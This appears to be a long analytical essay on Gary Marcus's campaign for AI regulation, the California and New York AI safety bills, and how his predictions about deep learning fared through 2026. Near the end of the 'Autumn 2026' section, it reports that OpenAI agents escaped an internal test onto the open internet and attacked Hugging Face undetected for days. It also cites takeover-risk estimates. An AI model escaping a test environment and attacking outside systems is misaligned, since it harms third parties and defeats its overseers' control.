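Marcus and Davis mentioned regulation in *Rebooting AI*, but they spent most of that book urging engineers to build machines with common sense and explicit reasoning. In the new book, Marcus says he still believes in that approach, and his eleventh demand would fund it. But he now thinks a good technical argument won't be enough because of how investors earn their money, so the public will have to apply pressure. He told Hendrix that a venture capitalist who takes 2 percent of a billion-dollar investment does well whether or not the investment succeeds. Investors therefore prefer plausible plans that need a great deal of money, such as scaling.

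Marcus proposed starting with a boycott of generative AI companies that use artists' work "without compensation or consent", in a passage that Kirkus Reviews quoted. He told Hendrix that users could return once the companies had paid artists and dealt with discrimination. He did not use generative AI himself, and thought that many companies would improve if everyone stopped for six months. The boycott would have affected chatbots already on the market, unlike the six-month pause proposed in 2023.

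Marcus compared chatbots to unsafe airplanes, which people would refuse to board. But passengers avoid a dangerous airplane to save their own lives, whereas much of the harm on Marcus's list falls on someone other than the user. A novelist's lost income, for example, does not hurt a student who gets useful help from a chatbot. Marcus acknowledged this difference and said that using the software had a moral downside, but consumers rarely give up something useful for that reason alone. He admitted he did not expect enough people to join a boycott, and none on that scale followed.

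### Reviews and replies

The New Yorker included the book in its best of 2024, and the Los Angeles Review of Books recommended it to readers unfamiliar with the main worries about generative AI. Kirkus Reviews gave it a star but found some of the proposals "more hopeful than realistic". Halpern also admired the book but doubted that an American AI agency was possible. She thought that a Republican president would never create one and that a Democrat who did would face hostile courts, since the Supreme Court had ruled in June 2024 that judges no longer had to defer to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws. Marcus himself told Hendrix that Congress would not create an agency soon.

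Rosen thought an agency was both unlikely and undesirable, and preferred enforceable standards written by industry associations. He also argued that many failures Marcus blamed on AI were human mistakes. When Gemini drew Black founding fathers of the United States, Marcus took it as proof that nobody knows how to build reliable guardrails. Rosen blamed the programmers' political assumptions, which Google corrected. Both explanations are partly right, because people at Google chose to encourage diversity, but a human illustrator given the same instruction would have known not to apply it to George Washington.

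Marcus called the broader objection, that regulation stifles innovation, a "lie" in The Deep View's *Gary Marcus on fighting for a positive AI future*. He said that rules had encouraged innovation in cars and aviation, and that the FDA had not made drug companies give up. These examples show that an industry can prosper under strict rules, but they don't show that any particular rule is worthwhile or that a government agency would write better rules than Rosen's associations. On the question of who should write the rules, Marcus relied on the argument that companies should not police themselves.

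### The demands by late 2026

Marcus had predicted that other countries would act before the United States, and he was right about transparency. Since August 2025 the European Union has required companies that release general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. A novelist may not be able to tell from a summary whether a particular book was included, so the requirement meets only part of the demand.

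Liability for AI companies advanced through the courts. In *Maybe Section 230 doesn’t shield AI companies from liability, after all*, Marcus welcomed a German ruling that treats false statements by Google's chatbot as Google's own speech. He now argued that Section 230 had never covered the output of a company's own software. If he is right, the professor could sue without the congressional repeal Marcus had urged in the book, though American courts could still disagree.

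In a Florida case involving more serious harm, Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its characters, died by suicide. In 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case, finding that the company could plausibly owe its users a duty of care, as SoftwareSeni's *Beyond Section 230* explains. The decision did not establish that the company was responsible. In Europe, a 2024 directive extends strict product liability to software, and governments have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It covers death, injury and damage to property but not harm to reputation, so it would not help the professor.

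Congress also acted against one of the twelve threats in May 2025, when the Take It Down Act made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. But Congress did not create the agency Marcus wanted. In June 2026, the *AI Tech Stack Governance Primer*, a paper by the investment firm Paladin Capital Group, was still urging Congress to give CAISI, a center for AI standards in the Commerce Department, a permanent legal basis as the federal authority on AI. California's governor had vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 twelve days after Marcus's book appeared.

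The closest thing to the treaty Marcus wanted is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature the month his book came out. The European Union and the United States signed it, but DataEthics.eu's *Gary Marcus’ New Book “Taming Silicon Valley”* urged governments to apply it also to private companies, which are the book's main subject.

In 2024 Marcus warned that big technology companies might act like Orwell's Big Brother. By October 2026, he was also worried that governments were subtly influencing LLMs. That makes independent oversight more important, but it also complicates the case for an agency, because a government with the power to hold back unsafe chatbots could also hold back those that don't give the answers officials prefer.

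## Capability skeptics and safety advocates in fights over AI law, 2024–2026

Marcus campaigned for a California bill while his book was at the printer, though the bill dealt with only one of the twelve threats in the book. State senator Scott Wiener had introduced the bill, Senate Bill 1047, in February 2024 to prevent catastrophes, such as a terrorist using AI to design a plague or shut down a power grid. Its best-known scientific supporters, Hinton and Bengio, were safety advocates, who fear above all that AI will become too powerful for anyone to control. Marcus, who thought AI was too unreliable to trust, also supported the bill.

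### What SB 1047 required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as both houses passed it that August, applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, at a computing cost above $100 million. Lovely (2024) wrote in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* that no known model had used that much computing power.

The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model that, with little supervision, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere, which fits Mitchell's point in Toronto about instructions already online.

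Suppose a company planned to spend $200 million on computing to train a model. Before starting, it would have to protect the model against theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and publish a safety plan. Before release, it would have to test whether the model could cause a critical harm or substantially help someone cause one, and it could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk. From 2026, an outside auditor would check its compliance every year. The company would have to tell California's attorney general about a safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it, and could not punish employees who reported dangers. If it broke the rules and somebody was hurt, the attorney general could seek damages and a penalty of up to 10 percent of the computing cost, here $20 million.

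Under SB 1047, no official would have to approve a model in advance. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership*, called the bill the "bare minimum" and noted that it created no licensing system. Marcus had asked the U.S. Senate for outside experts who could hold a product back, as the FDA does. The bill instead let the company judge the risk itself, though it might have to defend that judgment in court later.

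### Why Marcus supported a bill he found too narrow

In *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, Marcus wrote that the last-minute negotiations that weakened the bill broke his heart. Legislators had dropped a new state agency to monitor compliance and the threat of perjury charges for false safety certificates. They had also lowered the standard for developers from "reasonable assurance" that a model would do no harm to "reasonable care." Marcus thought the state could basically use the law only after something very bad had happened. He was nearly right, though the final text still allowed a suit over an imminent threat to public safety.

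Marcus supported the weaker bill mainly as a deterrent. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, had told him that AI companies already had a duty of reasonable care under ordinary law, but that the law cannot deter people who don't know it applies to them. Marcus also valued the bill's whistleblower protections and feared that if it failed, everyone would conclude that big technology companies always win.

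None of these reasons requires a belief that AI is close to human intelligence, so they fit his earlier warnings about mediocre AI.

In *Dear Fei-Fei*, Marcus replied to Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had attacked the bill in Fortune. Li argued that it would punish small developers, who cannot predict every use of their models. Marcus answered that developers would only have to take reasonable precautions against a short list of severe harms, and that a company able to spend $100 million on a training run is not small.

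But Marcus agreed with Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from Silicon Valley, that the bill was too narrow. Lofgren opposed it partly because it seemed "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" while largely ignoring misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes, a complaint Marcus quoted. He worried that legislators would pass the bill and think they had taken care of AI. Wiener replied that other California bills dealt with the problems Lofgren listed.

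### Why LeCun opposed it

LeCun also thought that LLMs would not lead to human-level AI, but he fought the bill. VentureBeat's *AI safety showdown* quotes him as saying that many of the bill's supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do. He blamed their inexperience and naivety about how hard the next steps in AI would be. He was responding to a letter, endorsed by Hinton, in which more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies warned of biological weapons and cyberattacks. If the dangers are remote, a law against them does little good, and even a modest burden may be too much.

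LeCun thought the harm would be large, warning that start-ups would "just die" without open-source AI. Li and others argued that the shutdown rule would make it impossible to release open-weight models, because nobody can switch off a copy on someone else's computer. The bill's text does not support this, since developers only had to be able to shut down copies they controlled. But they also had to take reasonable care that modified copies would not pose an unreasonable risk, and anyone who has a model's weights can try to remove its safeguards. A cautious company might therefore keep its weights private. Marcus's point about the short list of harms reduces this problem but does not remove it.

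The industry was mostly on LeCun's side. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Musk and Anthropic cautiously supported it. Anthropic supported it only after the amendments that had upset Marcus. Andrew Ng complained that the bill regulated a general-purpose technology instead of its applications. In *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024), Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, agreed with the aim of making developers accountable but pointed out that coalitions of researchers and public bodies might train large models too.

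Marcus and LeCun therefore disagreed less about LLMs than about how far to rely on their own forecasts and how valuable open release was. Marcus later wrote that he would not risk humanity's survival on his doubts about LLMs, and someone who thinks that way will accept some drawbacks of regulation as a precaution.

### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to the size threshold. He argued that a small, specialized model might be as dangerous as a giant one, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security" while applying strict standards to the most basic functions of a large system. He wanted rules that took into account whether a system makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. He also wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

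Newsom's reasoning resembles Marcus's 2023 argument that the danger of an AI system depends on what people let it do. But if a law is too narrow, legislators can pass a second one, as Marcus wanted. Zvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, did not believe at all that Newsom thought the bill was too narrow, and found a political calculation more plausible.

In Newsom's favor, he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days. Those bills also weaken the complaint that talk of catastrophe distracts governments from present harms, because in this case the same legislature worked on both.

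### SB 53, the RAISE Act and the attempt to bar state laws

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. It applies to developers who use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety plan and follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. The law also protects whistleblowers. Unlike SB 1047, it does not require outside audits or a way to shut models down, and it does not forbid releasing an unreasonably risky model. Jessica Newman, a researcher at Berkeley, said in a California State Senate press release that the law would build on companies' voluntary commitments and produce public information about threats.

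SB 53 meets LeCun's objection better than SB 1047 did, because a company can publish a safety plan whether or not it publishes its weights. But SB 53 still selects models by size, the feature Newsom had criticized most. His signature makes Zvi's doubts about the veto message look more reasonable.

In May 2025 the U.S. House passed a tax bill with a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. California legislators from both parties urged Congress to remove it, the news site IVN reported. The provision threatened laws on both deepfakes and catastrophes, so people who disagreed about the future of AI had the same reason to oppose it. The Senate removed it in July by a vote of 99 to 1. In December President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though the order cannot repeal them.

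Marcus had some sympathy with one argument for the ban. In his post on SB 1047, he wrote that a "messy state-by-state patchwork" might stifle AI development. But he wanted a federal law to replace the patchwork, and Congress had not passed one.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing, and harms of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53. *Testimony* (2026), a written statement to a state senate hearing in January, made a milder version of Lofgren's complaint. It accepted that the law must cover such crises, but objected that this idea of high risk left out "real and current harms", and asked for controls on AI systems of all sizes.

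### Shared rules and different reasons

Rules on liability, testing and transparency can each address the concerns of both capability skeptics and safety advocates. Testing a model before release can reveal dangerous mistakes, which worry Marcus, or dangerous capabilities, which worry Bengio. A company that has to publish its test results cannot easily hide either problem.

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay published in Asterisk in November 2025, shows how far such agreement can go. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini brought its writers together and wrote the first draft. Some of the others had written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon automates AI research and becomes superintelligent. They included Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had supported SB 1047. Narayanan, who had criticized the pause letter, and his Princeton colleague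 Sayash Kapoor also took part, although they expect much slower change. The whole group agreed that developers should have to disclose their safety measures, that independent auditors should examine models both during and after training, that whistleblowers need better protection, and that current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons. Since people with such different forecasts support these proposals, the case for them probably does not depend on either forecast.

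Skeptics and safety advocates find it harder to keep their agreement when a law has to be drafted. Marcus told GeekWire that nobody could audit how far biased LLMs were influencing hiring. A model trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations can reject job applicants, so a law with that threshold would miss many of the systems he had in mind. The threshold is useful to safety advocates because new and dangerous abilities are most likely to appear first in the largest models, and because it spares small developers the paperwork. A law written for Marcus's purposes would apply according to how a system is used and by how many people, and it would cover far more companies.

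The skeptics disagree with one another about open-weight models. Safety advocates worry about these models because a developer cannot recall one once people have downloaded it. Marcus called Meta careless for releasing LLaMA, which puts him closer to the safety advocates than to LeCun.

The allies also differ on which research to fund. Kokotajlo and the others recommended research that includes monitoring the reasoning that models write out and studying their inner workings, whereas Marcus wants governments to fund alternatives to LLMs. If he is right about LLMs, much of the research they recommended concerns systems that better ones will replace. If his alternative succeeds, it might also bring AGI sooner, which safety advocates would welcome only if that AGI were easier to control.

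### The charge of hype

A commenter on Marcus's post about SB 1047 called the bill a "gift to the industry", arguing that LLMs can only model language, so a law against the catastrophes they might cause gives official support to the companies' exaggerations. The commenter added that the law would create a business for auditors who could collect large fees without doing valuable work.

Supporters of the bill could answer that it required developers to test whether their models were dangerous, without assuming that any particular model was, and that a harmless model would pass. An unnecessary test also costs little compared with a $100 million training run. Wiener and two of the bill's sponsors told Lovely that they were far more concerned with catastrophes than with extinction, and a cyberattack can do $500 million in damage without superintelligence.

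The critics' complaint is more convincing as an objection to the campaign for the bill than to the bill itself. Supporters who talk about extinction may lead the public to overestimate today's chatbots, even if the rules they propose are sensible. Marcus had made the same complaint but still thought the rules were worth having. The reader's other premise, that LLMs can only model language, is harder to defend now that companies use them as agents that write and run programs.

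### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor are skeptics who draw a different conclusion about policy. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argued that AI would probably change society gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Their main answer to catastrophic risks was resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm. They also warned that drastic measures against superintelligence could make matters much worse.

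They developed the argument in May 2026 in Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. A government measure is more extraordinary, in their view, the more it has these features:

1. It restricts an activity because of harm that people expect, without clear evidence that the harm will happen.
2. It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as the maker of a tool that a criminal misuses.
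3. It bypasses the normal process of government, for instance through an emergency declaration.

SB 1047 had the first two features but not the third, since a legislature debated and passed it. Narayanan and Kapoor support audits and transparency. They mainly oppose licensing and limits on open-weight models, so they would also reject much of what Marcus proposed to the Senate.

They argue that controls on nuclear weapons work, as far as they do, because enriched uranium is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, since its basic methods are public and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so a government that restricts releases gains a few months at most. They would rather strengthen defenses against misuse. A company that sells synthetic DNA can stop a would-be terrorist by screening its orders, whether the terrorist used a closed model, an open one or none. Schools,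 hospitals and power companies could use AI to find weaknesses in their own software before attackers do.

Narayanan and Kapoor support this with the history of computer security. Programs that find software flaws on a scale no human could match have been freely available for years, and defenders adopted them. The two acknowledge that the early internet was less reassuring, because 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines. They also admit that American governments have been bad at the patient work resilience requires.

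Their case against restricting open-weight models is good if the gap is only a few months. Even then, defenders might use those months well, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing before release could help in this way. The argument is weaker against rules for what happens inside a company, because it is just as important for a developer to control its own models when others are available.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, denies that governments can set some risks aside as speculative, or that controlling AI is enough without giving it the right goals. A legal review in Jotwell points out that the argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as misinformation and deepfakes. A skeptic could therefore agree with Narayanan and Kapoor about licensing and with Marcus about deepfakes.

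### Autumn 2026

By September 2026 some executives were also asking for restraint. Amodei had said in June 2024 that SB 1047 came too early. He now called for leading companies to slow down, warning that rapid advances posed an existential threat, as PBS News' *Trump pushes back as AI leaders fuel calls* (2026) reported. Trump rejected more oversight. On 29 September he announced an agreement under which the companies would police themselves, according to PBS News' *Trump announces accord signed by top AI companies to 'self-police' development* (2026).

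Marcus appeared on television that evening in the PBS News interview *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026). He wanted the United States to set up independent evaluators. The student questions in PBS News Hour Classroom's *Should AI companies be allowed to 'self-regulate'?* (2026) indicate that he also considered some warnings about AI misguided. So he was still disputing some of his allies' claims about AI while asking for much the same oversight as they did.

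On 5 October, Marcus told Fox Business that AI would cost lives and that the White House's approach left infrastructure vulnerable (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*). The same day, three former AI lab researchers gave the New York City Council a much darker forecast. Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic in September, thought it "more likely than not that humanity loses control", possibly ending in extinction. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in three (Stan, 2026, *'More likely than not that humanity loses control'*).

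Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta could not put a number on the worst case. Nobody has a reliable way to calculate one, including Turner, who gave an estimate, so their lack of an answer is less damaging than it sounds. Associated Press' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reported that the company staff stressed their focus on safety and said AI was already improving people's lives. The council was considering ten bills.

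The former employees' accounts of how the companies work are better evidence than their forecasts. Coxon said that AI now wrote most of the companies' code and that staff no longer checked it very carefully. Marcus would object to that too, because unreliable software needs more checking. Turner criticized a plan for an industry-funded oversight body proposed by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Marcus had long argued that companies should not supervise themselves.

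Kokotajlo described a break-in at Hugging Face that July. OpenAI's agents had reached the open internet during an internal test and attacked the platform, and Kokotajlo said the company took days to find out. A safety advocate can cite this as AI escaping control, and Marcus can cite it as software that does not follow rules. It counts against LeCun's 2024 claim that people who warned of cyberattacks had a distorted view of near-term AI.

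It also exposes a gap in Marcus's 2023 plan, which concentrated on products before and after their release, whereas these agents did their damage during a test. SB 1047 would have applied from the start of training, but its 72-hour reporting period began only when the company learned of an incident. Auditors who examine models during training, as Kokotajlo, Narayanan and Kapoor had recommended, would have had a better chance of noticing in time.

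## Marcus's prediction that deep learning would hit a wall, and how it fared

Marcus's reputation as a scientist depended partly on AI staying weak, though his case for regulation did not. He had said for years that deep learning would not lead to reliable general intelligence, and he made several forecasts that other people could check. By late 2026, his forecasts that progress would slow had failed badly, while those that AI would keep making strange mistakes were much more accurate.

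### The essay of March 2022

Marcus set out his case against scaling in his Nautilus essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), almost nine months before ChatGPT was released. The essay begins with Hinton's 2016 claim that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outdo them within five years. Marcus wrote that six years later, it had not replaced a single radiologist.

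Marcus thought deep learning worked best where rough answers are good enough, such as finding a picture of a rabbit on a phone. He argued, as he had in *Rebooting AI*, that it struggles with cases unlike its training data. A Tesla driving itself, for example, failed to recognize a person holding up a stop sign in the middle of the road. Marcus and Davis had also given GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person with a cold who absentmindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story by having the person drink the mixture and die.

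OpenAI's answer to such failures was scaling. In 2020 its researchers found that language models improve predictably as they grow and train on more data, a pattern they called scaling laws. Marcus objected that the laws described how well a model predicts words, not how well it understands them. He added that they were observed trends, like Moore's law for computer chips, and could stop holding. He suspected this was already happening, because studies at DeepMind and elsewhere showed bigger models gaining less on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

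His remedy was neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules, logic or programs. A conventional program manipulates symbols, which are codes that stand for things, using rules that apply to every case. Given x = y + 2 and y = 12, it substitutes 12 for y and gets 14, and it would work equally well with a number it had never processed before. A neural network is not guaranteed to handle new numbers correctly. Marcus's favorite evidence was a 2021 competition to play NetHack, a computer game that generates a new dungeon every time. A purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entries by three to one.

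In a later interview with CACM, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, Marcus said the essay was about why scaling would not reach AGI. Nobody can refute that claim until somebody builds AGI by scaling. But he also suggested in the essay that returns were already diminishing in 2022, and GPT-4 disproved that within a year. Marcus more or less conceded the point in April 2024, writing in *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns* that GPT-4 was vastly better than GPT-3, and that the wall he had warned of in 2022 "may finally be approaching".

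### Forecasts with dates and stakes

At the end of May 2022, Musk said he expected AGI by 2029. Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against it in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*. He listed five things he predicted AI would still be unable to do in 2029: follow a film, answer questions about a novel reliably, work as a cook in any kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert, and turn any published proof into a form that a computer can check. Musk would win if AI could do three of them. Other people matched the stake and brought it to $500,000, but Musk never took the bet. Marcus didn't add until June 2024, two years after making the offer, that a single system would have to do all three, though that is a sensible condition for a bet about general intelligence.

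Marcus made seven forecasts on Christmas Day 2022, in *What to Expect When You’re Expecting … GPT-4*. He guaranteed that "minds will be blown", but he also predicted that GPT-4 would make stupid errors, reason unreliably, hallucinate often, produce output that other programs could not depend on, fall short of AGI, and fail to follow human values consistently. His seventh forecast was that, within a decade, researchers would move from scaling LLMs to combining them with other techniques, and AGI would come from systems in which an LLM was only one part.

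In August 2023 Marcus warned that generative AI might turn out to be a financial dud. In April 2024 he argued that LLMs had entered a period of diminishing returns. He plotted scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and found large jumps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but only a small one to the new GPT-4 Turbo. Since a model that already scores 85 percent has little room to improve, he also checked a word puzzle on which models were still far below good human players, and saw the same pattern. The two graphs were reasonable evidence of a slow year, but they cannot show much about the next decade because they ended in minor updates of one model.

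By November, Marcus thought it was settled that LLMs had reached diminishing returns, and he said so in *CONFIRMED*. His main evidence was that the investor Marc Andreessen had said the same on a podcast and a journalist had reported that improvement was slowing with OpenAI's next model, Orion.

Musk had also predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any one person around the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet against that too, and an investor proposed raising the stake to $10 million, as Marcus recounted in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*.

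The most carefully drafted bet is the one in Marcus and Brundage's *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, dated 30 December 2024. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had just left OpenAI, bet that AI would be able to do at least eight of these ten things by the end of 2027:

1. Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes, and summarize it accurately.
2. Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond its literal text.
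3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious hallucinations.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description or with a non-expert.
7. Write books that could win a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
8. Write screenplays that could win an Oscar, on the same condition.
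9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, on the same condition.
10. Translate published proofs into a form that a computer can check.

If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice, and if Marcus wins, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Both promised to donate their stake whatever the result, so the bet decides only who picks the charity. Judges acceptable to both will rule, and they may allow some tailoring of the system to each task, using roughly $1 million in computing and ten weeks of one person's work. The ten-to-one odds suggest that Brundage was very confident, since someone betting only for money would need to be about 91 percent sure of winning to accept them. Marcus asked readers not to infer his own confidence from the odds. Early in 2025, forecasters gave Marcus an 83 percent chance of winning in Metaculus' *Who will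 win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*.

### What AI could do by late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In March 2025 the best horizon on its mostly software tasks was about an hour, and METR found that it had been doubling roughly every seven months. In November 2026 METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. By this measure, progress sped up after Marcus declared that diminishing returns had been confirmed.

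The same thing happened outside software. ARC-AGI-3, a descendant of the abstract puzzles that Mitchell has also used to test machines, puts a model in an unfamiliar game-like environment without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1 percent. Eight months later, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent. In 2022 Marcus had used NetHack to argue that deep learning struggles when it cannot memorize the board, so the later scores count directly against him.

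The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 met it on 41.3 percent.

Mathematics changed the most. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 papers of new results, and Aaronson (2026) discussed them the next day in *The Mathocalypse*. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof, produced with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Aaronson (2026) reported this under the headline *The stochastic parrots have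 apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. He was making fun of the phrase "stochastic parrots" from the 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, which Marcus had quoted with approval in his essay about the wall.

Like Marcus, the Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt, who had helped clarify the proof task in the Brundage bet, underestimated AI. In 2025 he bet separately that it would not soon write a mathematics paper worthy of a leading journal. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reported in August 2026 that he had conceded. Litt's bet concerned only mathematics, whereas Marcus had argued that AI progress would slow in general, which it did not.

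These results make the offer to Musk look poor, even though three years remain. AI can now produce very long formal proofs, and forecasters on Metaculus had already given a 96 percent chance that AI would complete more than two of the five tasks before 2030. Alpöge's 17.4 million lines do not settle whether AI has completed the programming task, because he is an expert and built on an enormous library.

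The Brundage bet is closer than one would expect from the benchmarks, because Brundage loses if AI fails more than two of the tasks. If the judges find that no AI has written either a Pulitzer-caliber book or an Oscar-caliber screenplay, he needs AI to have done all the others, including making a Nobel-caliber discovery. The judges might accept a major mathematical proof as that discovery, or they might decide that mathematics doesn't count as science under the bet. They would also have to decide how little human involvement is little enough.

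### Mistakes and hallucinations

Marcus graded his own GPT-4 forecasts in *Review of past predictions* (2025). He found that they had largely held true for every model released in 2024, with the seventh still pending. He was right about GPT-4, but most of the forecasts had no threshold. A prediction that a model will make "a significant number" of stupid errors is almost certain to come true, because even a very good model makes a significant number of errors if millions of people use it. He later reissued the GPT-4 essay as *What to Expect When You’re Expecting … GPT-5*, changing almost nothing but the model's name. The old problems had persisted, but his wording would also have fitted a model with a tenth as many of them.

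Marcus was more specific in one of the seven, saying that nobody could reliably connect GPT-4's output to other software. In August 2024 OpenAI reported a test in which models had to return data in a complicated format that another program required, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 succeeded less than 40 percent of the time. So he was right about that model. By 2026, however, companies were selling agents built to operate other software, which would not work at the old failure rate.

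Hallucination has fallen more unevenly. OpenAI reported in April 2025 that o3 gave false answers to 33 percent of the questions in a test about people, twice the rate of the older o1. That August it reported that GPT-5, when it could search the web, was about 45 percent less likely than GPT-4o to make a factual error. OpenAI was testing its own products, and it used different tests. The results suggest that hallucination is declining but that a more capable model is not necessarily more truthful, which is close to what Marcus said in 2022.

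Models with impressive scores in 2026 still fail often. A model with a 27-hour time horizon fails half of the tasks of that length, and an agent with a 41 percent success rate on freelance projects fails on most of them. The Hugging Face break-in suggests that Marcus was also right to expect these systems to remain hard to control. In *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, the engineer Jay Kruer points out that software firms still hire mediocre programmers who would score far below the models on the usual benchmarks, presumably because the models need so much supervision. This evidence is indirect, since firms are slow to change how they hire, but a firm that could safely let a model write its code unsupervised would have a strong reason to do so.

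| Forecast | Test | What happened by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022: deep learning may already be near the limits of scaling | Whether new models keep improving | GPT-4 was far better than GPT-3, and later models far better than GPT-4 | Wrong about the timing |
| May 2022: no AGI in 2029 | AI does fewer than three of five tasks | AI writes very long formal proofs; Musk never took the bet | Open, but leaning against Marcus |
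| December 2022: GPT-4 will err, hallucinate and fall short of AGI | Mostly no threshold | It did all three | Right |
| December 2022: the field will turn to combining LLMs with other techniques | Within a decade | Companies added code execution, search and proof checkers, and kept scaling | Partly right so far |
| August 2023: generative AI may be a financial dud | No date or threshold | Revenue grew enormously; AI shares fell in autumn 2026 | Open, but much later than he expected |
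| April 2024: no AI smarter than any person by the end of 2025 | Musk's own deadline | The best agent managed 2.5 percent of freelance projects in October 2025 | Right |
| April and November 2024: LLMs have reached diminishing returns | Gains on benchmarks | Time horizons doubled faster than before | Wrong |
| December 2024: Brundage will lose | AI does fewer than eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 | The judges have not ruled | Open |

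### Did the symbols do it?

Marcus disputes the verdict on diminishing returns. On a podcast with the investor Jim Chanos in September 2026, he said that pure scaling had run its course by about 2024. He argued that the improvements since then have come from code interpreters and harnesses, both borrowed from the symbolic tradition. A code interpreter lets a model run the programs it writes. A harness is the software around a model that keeps its notes, calls its tools and makes it try again. Marcus thinks companies are reluctant to admit this because investors backed them on the claim that more money and more scale would solve everything.

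Marcus has a point about pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building an LLM. OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, an expensive model with modest gains, and Sutskever had already told a conference that pretraining as the field knew it would end. Companies got more from reasoning models, which learn by trial and error to work through a problem in many written steps. These models still rely on deep learning, but companies are scaling a different part of the process. They are the largest change since 2024, and an account of progress that covers only harnesses and interpreters omits them.

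Researchers can sometimes measure how much the neural network and the conventional code around it each contribute. In OpenAI's formatting test, a newer model trained for the task got the format right 93 percent of the time. Engineers then added a conventional program that rules out any next word that would break the format, and the score rose to 100 percent. The network accounted for most of the score, but only the rules could guarantee the correct format, and a 7 percent failure rate would matter to a bank that processes a million transactions. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent with the standard setup and 100 percent with one adapted to OpenAI's models. The adapted setup made a big difference, but the leading models had started the year at under 1 percent, so most of the improvement came on the standard setup.

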